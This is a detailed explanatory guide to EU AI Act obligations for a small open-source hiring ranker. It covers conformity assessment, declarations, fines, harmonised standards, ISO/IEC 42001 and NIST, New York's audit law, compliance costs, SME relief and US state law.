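The people who built the ranker also decide whether it passes, which is the obvious weakness of self-assessment. The Commission can require notified bodies for the other Annex III areas without a new law, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to take over. Meanwhile, the maintainers could ask an outsider to read the file before signing anything.

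### Declaration, CE marking and registration

**The declaration of conformity** (Article 47) is a signed, machine-readable statement that the system meets the requirements. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by drawing it up. Because the ranker processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the ranker complies with EU data protection law, so the maintainers should confirm that it does before they sign.

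The declaration must be in a language that authorities in every Member State where the system is available can easily understand. This could be a nuisance for a tool that anyone in the EU can download. The maintainers could start with English and the language of the firm's country, and ask other authorities what they accept.

**The CE marking** (Article 48) can be digital if users can easily reach it through the system's interface or a machine-readable code. The maintainers could put it on the page that shows the ranked list. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. An employer who sees a CE marking without a number can assume that only the provider has checked the tool.

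Article 49 covers **registration**. The provider must register itself and the system in the EU database before release. Public authorities must also register their use of an Annex III system, so a town council would have its own entry but the 40-person firm would not. Law enforcement and migration systems are listed in a non-public section, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

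### When a change restarts the process

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer will use it. The maintainers can reuse the parts of the file that the change does not affect, but they have to repeat the three checks and update the declaration.

| Change to the ranker | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording on the review page | Probably not |
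| Retraining every January, with the method and tests already in the file | Probably not, if the new version passes those tests |
| Using applicants' postcodes as a factor | Probably, because it could introduce bias that the first assessment did not cover |
| Ranking current staff for promotion | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

Version 3.3, which accidentally brought career gaps back into the score, is harder to classify. The change was unplanned and affected compliance, so it seems to fit the definition of a substantial modification. But the maintainers did not know about it when they released the update. Unless they test each version before release, they cannot tell whether it needs a new assessment.

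### Who checks afterwards

After a system is released, national market surveillance authorities can examine its documentation, test it and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can demand source code only if they need it and other methods have failed. This limit hardly matters to a project whose code is already public. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can complain to an authority if they believe that someone has broken the Act.

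Cooley explains that the AI Office has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. National authorities keep authority over systems in certain areas, such as law enforcement and financial institutions. A national authority would therefore supervise the ranker, even if the maintainers added an outside company's language model to summarise CVs.

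### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets three maximum fines. Each is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The last two columns apply the lower limit to a firm with an assumed turnover of €5 million and to the maintainers, who earn €2,400 a year from their support contract.

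| Breach | General maximum | Firm with €5 million | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €350,000 | €168 |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | €150,000 | €72 |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €50,000 | €24 |

A fine of €72 would not deter anyone. It follows from the wording if the maintainers' turnover is only what they earn from support, though an authority might look for a way around this result. The maintainers have more to fear from an order to withdraw the ranker or a claim by a rejected applicant. Data protection law also has its own fines, without the same lower cap for small firms.

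Even a fine at the lower cap of €15 million could bankrupt a company with a few dozen staff. These figures are maximums, and when setting a fine, authorities must consider factors such as the gravity of the breach, the harm it caused and the size of the company.

### What a harmonised standard does

The maintainers could self-assess without a standard by explaining in their file how they met each requirement. A harmonised standard gives them a method to follow, and under Article 40, a system that conforms to one cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still find a breach, but it would have to show why following the standard was not enough.

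CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies comment on each draft during the enquiry stage and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. After publication, the European Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal.

Of the main standards, only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The citation took effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Guides that still call the standard "prEN 18286" are out of date, since "prEN" marks a draft.

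The table combines the status list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with the data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Both sources date from July. None of the drafts appears to have become a cited standard by early December.

| Standard | Subject | Main article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited |
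| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | In development in July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Consultation expected in September 2026 |
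| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in July |

The Commission cited EN 18286 about a year after its enquiry began. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it around May 2027, about half a year before the high-risk rules apply. The standard on bias, which matters most to the ranker, would follow in the autumn, leaving providers only a couple of months to use it.

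CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the committee go faster by skipping the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so the first version could contain errors that reviewers had already pointed out. National bodies did hold a formal vote on EN 18286.

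The development of these standards raises concerns about transparency as well as speed. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because a standard on bias could settle questions that legislators left open, and rejected applicants have little chance of following a technical committee's work.

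### What EN 18286 does and does not prove

EN 18286 covers the provider's procedures for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It does not set the limit for bias, so the maintainers could follow it perfectly and still have a ranker that puts qualified women too low. CEN-CENELEC therefore exaggerates when it writes that the standard "changes everything".

The standard's legal effect is also less clear than its citation suggests. Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the duties on general-purpose models, but it does not mention Article 17, which covers quality management. The Commission presumably cited the standard because it wants it to count for Article 17, and an authority would find it hard to fault procedures that follow it. Even so, the citation may not settle every dispute about that article.

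The maintainers can get a different presumption of conformity without applying a standard. Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of its intended use is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement in Article 10(4). Records of recent office applications from the firm's own country would be a good start, but they would not prove that the data are free of bias.

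If standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write common specifications under Article 41. These create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so in practice they are harder to ignore than a standard.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

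ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. An independent body can audit an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate. Customers may find the certificate useful, but it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal.

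CEN and CENELEC are considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* says the draft has been at the enquiry stage since November 2025 and gives a publication date of January 2028, a month after the high-risk rules start. Even after publication, the standard could create a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had cited it.

The deeper problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation, whereas the AI Act regulates individual systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risk without finding out whether its hiring tool treats women fairly. Under the standard, the company also sets many of its own objectives, while the Act requires it to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

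A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 still has a head start. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* lists an annex in the draft European standard comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001, which the company could use to find which procedures it can keep. Two volunteers would gain much less from paying for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first, and would do better to start with EN 18286 if they want a standard at all.

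NIST does not certify organisations or systems against its framework. Users set their own risk tolerance, so it is hard to see what a certificate could mean. A consultant can review a company's work and issue a document, but the review would be based on the consultant's own criteria.

### Paying to read the standards

Standards bodies sell most of their standards, and the prices are expensive for a volunteer project. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells its edition of draft EN 18286 from €149.80. If the eight standards on quality, risk, logging, transparency, oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data each cost that much, the set would cost about €1,200, which is half of what the maintainers earn from support in a year. National bodies charge different prices for the same European standard, so comparing them before buying could save money.

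A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice supports another option for small projects, which is to request harmonised standards from the Commission. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people's interest in knowing the law outweighs the reasons for secrecy.

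The maintainers should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission under the EU's rules on access to documents. The ruling concerned access on request, so it did not oblige standards bodies to put everything online. The Court also did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, so the maintainers could read and follow the text but should not copy it into their public repository. The Court's reasoning does not clearly extend to drafts or to ISO/IEC 42001, which have no such legal effect.

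The rules may change again, because the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that works on open technology.

### New York City's audit law

These procedures help applicants only if they change what companies do. The closest test so far comes from New York City, which has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

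For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the documents the law requires from 391 employers, searching much as a job seeker would. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer without an audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. The investigators could not tell which from a website, and the researchers call this situation "null compliance". The study also could not show whether the audits made hiring fairer, because it did not compare hiring before and after the law.

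Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been that fair, but the published results are probably better than audit results overall, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not cover it.

The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

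The word "potential" matters because the auditors, too, were unsure which tools the law covers. The 32 companies also cannot represent all employers in the city. Still, two groups looked at the same companies and reached very different results, which suggests that the department was not looking hard enough. The low number of complaints is not reassuring either, because applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them.

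### What New York's experience means for the AI Act

The AI Act avoids part of New York's problem. Providers that rely on an exception in Article 6(3) have to register, so an authority can see and challenge that decision. The Act also places most duties on the provider, who knows how the tool works, while New York's law relies on employers.

But a provider that decides its tool is outside Annex III will not register it, and an authority may never hear of it. The Act also does not require providers to publish their full test results, so outsiders will have less to examine than New York's law was meant to give them. Authorities that wait for complaints could easily repeat the city's experience. They would learn more by searching for hiring tools on sale and asking why some are missing from the database.

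### When audits do change behaviour

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found a clearer effect in *Actionable Auditing*. An earlier public audit had named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ as companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. When the researchers repeated the test, the companies' error rates for that group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

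Five companies are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose at random which to name. The three named companies may also have focused on doing well in that test. Still, the comparison suggests that publishing a company's results under its name can lead to quick improvements, at least when anyone can repeat the measurement.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some industrial plants to a new audit system. Auditors normally worked for the plants they inspected and often reported pollution as just below the legal limit. Under the new system, a central fund paid them, the researchers assigned them to plants at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

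Pollution is easier to measure than unfair hiring, so the result may not carry over fully. But AI providers normally choose and pay their notified bodies, and companies choose and pay the auditors who certify them under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation and official supervision reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it. Random rechecks by a market surveillance authority would be a sensible addition, and would also help with systems that providers assess themselves.

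### No measured effect on harm from NIST or ISO/IEC 42001

No published study appears to have measured whether the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm from AI. The number of companies using them would not show this, because a company can adopt a framework without changing its product. A lower incident rate among adopters would not show it either, since careful companies are probably more likely to adopt a framework.

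The closest evidence concerns ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted it with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is weak evidence about AI because ISO 9001 is not mainly about safety, but it shows that a management standard can benefit a company without doing much to protect the people at risk.

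Researchers could run a better study of AI by offering help with the NIST framework to a randomly chosen half of a group of small hiring-tool providers, then running the same test CVs through every provider's tool a year later. If the tools from the providers offered help treated applicants more fairly, the framework was probably part of the reason. Until someone does this, the maintainers have better evidence for publishing a test that others can repeat than for buying a certificate.

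## What a small project can claim, and what it costs

Two volunteers are unlikely to pay for a certificate, but employers will still want to know whether they can trust the applicant ranker. To answer them, a small project can state that the rules do not apply to it, supply evidence customers can use, restrict what users may do, seek certification, or publish a comparison of its practice with the NIST framework. It can also combine these approaches.

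### Disclaimers, evidence, licences and certificates

Stating that a release is only for research takes little effort. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes in the model card for its Pythia language models that they are for research and not for deployment. This statement describes the models' purpose, which the group knows, and makes no claim about the law. It is credible because the group's conduct matches it. The maintainers could not credibly make the same statement while selling support to an employer.

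Pythia is also a good example of supplying evidence. EleutherAI published the training data and many intermediate versions of each model, so a company that built a high-risk system on Pythia could describe the data in its own Annex IV file without asking anyone. The maintainers could publish their test script, results, known faults and a description of the hiring records they used. An employer could rerun the script on its own applicants. Supplying evidence is probably the most useful of the five positions for most small projects, because customers can check the evidence themselves.

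Some projects restrict uses by licence. BigScience, a large research collaboration that relied on volunteers, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that bans certain uses, including medical advice and fully automated decisions that harm people's legal rights. A ban on high-risk uses can spare a provider some work under the AI Act, but restrictions on use can make a model lose its open-source exemption. They are also hard to enforce. The maintainers could forbid employers to use the ranker for dismissals, but they could not forbid its use for recruitment, because that is its whole purpose.

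Certification suits small projects least. It makes sense mainly for a small company whose customers will not buy without it.

### What a self-made mapping proves

A mapping is a table that matches one set of requirements with another. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) maps all 72 subcategories of the NIST framework to the AI Adoption Controls Framework, a set of measures that Saxton alone wrote for organisations that use AI. Saxton counts 47 subcategories as met directly and 25 as met in part. He drafted the mapping with AI help on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day.

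The mapping shows that somebody has gone through the whole NIST framework looking for gaps. Saxton's notes on those gaps are the most useful part. For Govern 1.5, for example, Saxton writes that the controls lack planned monitoring of the risk management process between audits. A reader can check that comment and decide whether it matters.

The mapping only compares two documents, so it does not show that any organisation carries out the controls or that they prevent harm. "Directly" also refers to controls at Level 3, so an organisation at a lower level could fall short.

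The page also doesn't show that anyone independent has confirmed the matches. Saxton rates 62 of them as high confidence, 10 as medium and none as low. If the review took a full eight-hour day, each item got less than seven minutes. That is enough time to catch an obvious mistake, but probably not to work out whether a control would achieve what NIST wants. The subcategories are also not equally important, so 47 out of 72 does not make the controls "65% NIST compliant".

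A mapping is easier to check when it follows a published method. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act* (2026) uses a NIST method in which the author states whether two requirements are equal, whether they overlap, or whether one contains the other, and gives a reason. Two people using this method can still disagree, but they can see where they disagree.

The maintainers have an advantage over both documents because they can map what they actually do. Three rows might look like this:

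| Subcategory | Practice | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 (roles) | Both maintainers approve each release | Signed approvals in the repository | Nobody can stand in for an absent maintainer |
| Measure 2.11 (fairness) | They compare shortlisting rates for women and men | Test script and results | No tests for age, ethnicity or disability |
| Manage 2.4 (switching off a faulty system) | They withdraw the version and warn users | Public list of withdrawn versions | Old copies keep running |

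The third column does most of the work. Without it, an employer has to take the maintainers' word for everything in the second.

### Which public statements are sound

Projects often reduce all this to a few words on a website. The table shows how well some common statements would apply to the ranker in December 2026.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We planned our fairness tests with NIST AI RMF 1.0, and here are the results" | Sound | It is specific, and a reader can check it |
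| "Uses the NIST framework" | Sound if true, but weak | The project may have used one subcategory or all 72 |
| "Aligned with the NIST framework" | Misleading without details | "Aligned" has no fixed meaning, and NIST sets no limit on bias that a project could fail |
| "NIST certified" | False | NIST does not certify organisations or systems against the framework |
| "AI Act compliant" | Misleading | The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and nobody has assessed the ranker against them |
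| "ISO/IEC 42001 certified software" | False | The certificate covers an organisation, not its product |
| "Exempt from the AI Act because it is open source" | False | The open-source exemption does not cover systems released as high-risk |

The claim "AI Act compliant" will mean more in December 2027, when a provider can point to a signed declaration of conformity for a particular version. It will still be misleading for a general software library, because the high-risk requirements apply to finished systems with an intended purpose. The last statement in the table is false even if the maintainers are outside the Act, because the open licence is not the reason they are outside it.

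False claims can also break other laws. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders from telling consumers that a public body has approved a product when it has not, and a separate directive covers misleading advertising to businesses.

Suppose the ranker's website currently carries this sentence:

> Our NIST-certified, bias-free ranker is fully compliant with the EU AI Act.

The maintainers could replace it with this:

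> The ranker helps small firms shortlist applicants for office jobs, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027, and the maintainers have not yet assessed the ranker against them. They planned their tests with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, but NIST has not reviewed the work. The instructions for use report how many women and men reached the shortlist in tests on invented and real applications. Nobody has tested whether age, ethnicity or disability affects the ranking.

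The new version is less impressive, and some employers will choose a competitor that still claims to be free of bias. But the new version points the other employers to results they can compare, and the maintainers will not have to defend a claim they cannot support.

### What the Commission expected compliance to cost

The official estimate comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, document SWD(2021) 84. It puts the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. The estimate has these components:

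| Component | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Providing information | €3,627 | Provider |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Only providers that do not already follow good practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Deployer |

The first three add up to €10,780. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, so it estimated the cost at €6,000 to €7,000. It described this as 4–5% of the development cost, but the figures work out to 3.5% to 4.1%. The maintainers do not need a notified body, which would add €3,000 to €7,500 for a review of the documentation.

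Even the lower figure is a lot for a small provider. It is about a tenth of the average annual value added of a firm with fewer than ten staff, which the Commission puts at €69,000. The maintainers earn €2,400 a year from support. If they already work to professional standards, compliance would cost them two and a half to three years of that income. If they do not, they also have to pay for robustness and accuracy and cannot deduct the third, so the total is about €21,500, or nearly nine years of income.

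The Commission acknowledged that the costs would affect smaller firms more than large ones, because smaller firms have fewer products and customers to spread them over. It decided against exempting smaller firms because a small company's software can affect millions of people.

The estimate also assumed that harmonised standards would be available. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission estimated that costs would be 34% higher without them. It asked companies how much they expected costs to rise:

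| Expected increase | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13.33% |
| 20–50% | 26.67% |
| Could not say | The rest (40%) |

The Commission does not explain how it got from these answers to 34%. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the next two gives exactly that figure, but only if respondents who could not say are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57%. The percentages would also fit as few as 15 answers to this question, so neither average is reliable. It is still reasonable to expect higher costs while most of the standards are missing.

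### Why other estimates are so much higher

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), researchers who had worked on the study behind the Commission's assessment called this a gross exaggeration. They wrote that the Center had apparently applied a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI, although the study expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. The 17% was also an estimate for companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

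CEPS was defending its own study, but the arithmetic supports its claim. The five components in the cost table add up to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. That total includes human oversight, which deployers pay for, and applies only to companies that start from nothing.

The more serious dispute is about quality management. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The Commission left this out of its per-system estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including the cost would be misleading. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021) also points out that the Commission excluded some cost categories that its supporting study had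 counted.

The Commission's reasoning works for a maker of medical devices, which needed such a system before the AI Act, but not for a new software company, let alone two volunteers. But €193,000 is too high for the maintainers, because their procedures can be in proportion to their size and could fit in a short document. Their real cost is probably somewhat above the Commission's estimate and far below CEPS's.

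Industry groups quote even higher figures. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) gives initial costs of up to €319,000 for a small or medium-sized company, plus up to €150,000 a year, citing the Commission's original impact assessment for the first figure. That figure is not in the assessment's sections on compliance costs and small firms, though it may come from an annex. The statement also cites a figure of €600,000 from a paper published with the German AI Association. This includes more than €200,000 for external certification, which most providers of Annex III systems do not need.

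These figures are all estimates that depend on assumptions about what companies will do, because the requirements have not yet applied to anyone.

Reading the rules also takes time. The German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2026), reports that a small legal technology company counted about 1,000 pages of applicable material and could not study it systematically. At two minutes a page, reading it all would take more than 33 hours. The complaint is believable, even though the association lobbies for such companies. A project with one product can skip much of the material by working out its role and risk tier first.

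### What relief small firms get

The Digital Omnibus extended several kinds of relief for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. According to the Council of the EU's summary of the Commission's definition, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

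**Simpler documents and quality systems.** The Commission expected simplified documentation to save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system, based on an assumed 25% cut in the roughly €8,000 cost of documentation and information. It also estimated that about 7,000 more companies could use the simplified quality management system, but did not calculate how much each would save.

**Lower fees.** Notified bodies must take a provider's size into account when they set their fees. This helps a small company that sells face recognition, for example, but not the maintainers, who don't have to pay a notified body. Registration in the EU database is their only official procedure with a cost estimate, which the Commission put at two and a half hours of work, or €100.

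**Sandboxes.** Access to a regulatory sandbox is normally free for SMEs, and the supervising authority also advises participants on the rules. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act but remains liable for any damage it causes. It also receives a report it can use later to show compliance.

Cooley explains that the Digital Omnibus created an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office with priority for SMEs, start-ups and small mid-caps, in addition to the national sandboxes due by August 2027. The Commission proposed it for systems that the AI Office supervises, so the ranker would probably have to use a national one.

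There is little evidence yet on whether these sandboxes work. Before the deadline moved, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that the EU project supporting the sandboxes would not deliver its final guidance until July 2026. Spain ran an early pilot, which led to AESIA's guides for providers. Those guides help companies outside the pilot, but they do not show whether the participants saved money or built fairer systems.

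The Commission's 2021 assessment cites a study in which financial companies that entered a sandbox then raised an average of 15% more capital over two years. That is encouraging for start-ups looking for investors, but it does not show that customers were safer, and it is no benefit to a volunteer project that does not want investors.

The maintainers should apply only if they have a question an authority can answer, such as whether a trial on real applicants needs approval. For general advice, the Spanish guides would be quicker.

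### Where following NIST helps in US law

In the United States, following the NIST framework can have limited legal value. The clearest example is the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a law in force since 1 January 2026. It bans several uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It covers developers whose systems anyone offers, sells or gives away in Texas, so it could apply to maintainers even if their system is a free download.

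A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, provided that the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. Following a framework is not a defence unless the defendant also discovers the violation. A defendant that discovers it through testing or a user's complaint has the same defence without following any framework.

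It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means for guidance that lets users choose which parts to follow. Dated records of what a project chose, and why, would probably be more convincing than a mapping written after a complaint arrived.

The defence may matter little for a biased hiring tool, because unequal results are not enough to prove intent under the Texas law. The faulty version 3.3 of the ranker, which marked women down by accident, would probably not break that law. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation first. After that, penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

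NIST records could be more useful earlier in the process. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for a system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A project that has worked through Map and Measure can supply most of this from its files.

Colorado has dropped a similar defence. Its 2024 AI law would have protected some companies that followed the NIST framework and corrected their own violations. That law will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start. The replacement drops the defences, the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory risk management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

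The new Colorado law applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It still requires transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). Advice to adopt the NIST framework to gain a legal defence in Colorado is therefore out of date.

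### What to do with two days or two months

A team with two days should find out where it stands and test for the worst problem:

1. Write one paragraph on what the system is for and who will use it. Compare it with Article 5, Annex I, Annex III and Article 50 of the AI Act.
2. Decide who the provider is, and record the reasons and the date.
3. List the three worst things the system could do to people. Set a limit for the most serious one.
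4. Run one test against that limit.
5. Publish the purpose, the result, the untested risks and a contact address. Remove any claim that the project cannot support.

If the first step shows that the system is high-risk and the team is its provider, the team will not be able to meet the requirements in two days, but it can use that time to decide whether the project is worth the work.

With two months, the same team could get most of the way:

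| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete the five steps above |
| 2 | Write the risk register, and look for design changes before writing warnings |
| 3 and 4 | Commit a test plan with thresholds to the repository, then run the tests |
| 5 | Fix what failed and test again on new data |
| 6 | Write notes under the nine Annex IV headings, then the instructions for use |
| 7 | Set up logging, a monitoring rule and a way to withdraw faulty versions |
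| 8 | Have an outsider read the file, then decide on release |

Two people who each spend ten hours a week on this have 160 hours over eight weeks. The Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 comes to 150 to 175 hours at the €40 an hour it used for registration, so the plan is tight but plausible. The quality management procedures and the formal steps of self-assessment, declaration and registration would take extra time.

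If the system still fails its own limit after week 5, the team should spend the remaining weeks on the fault and postpone the release.
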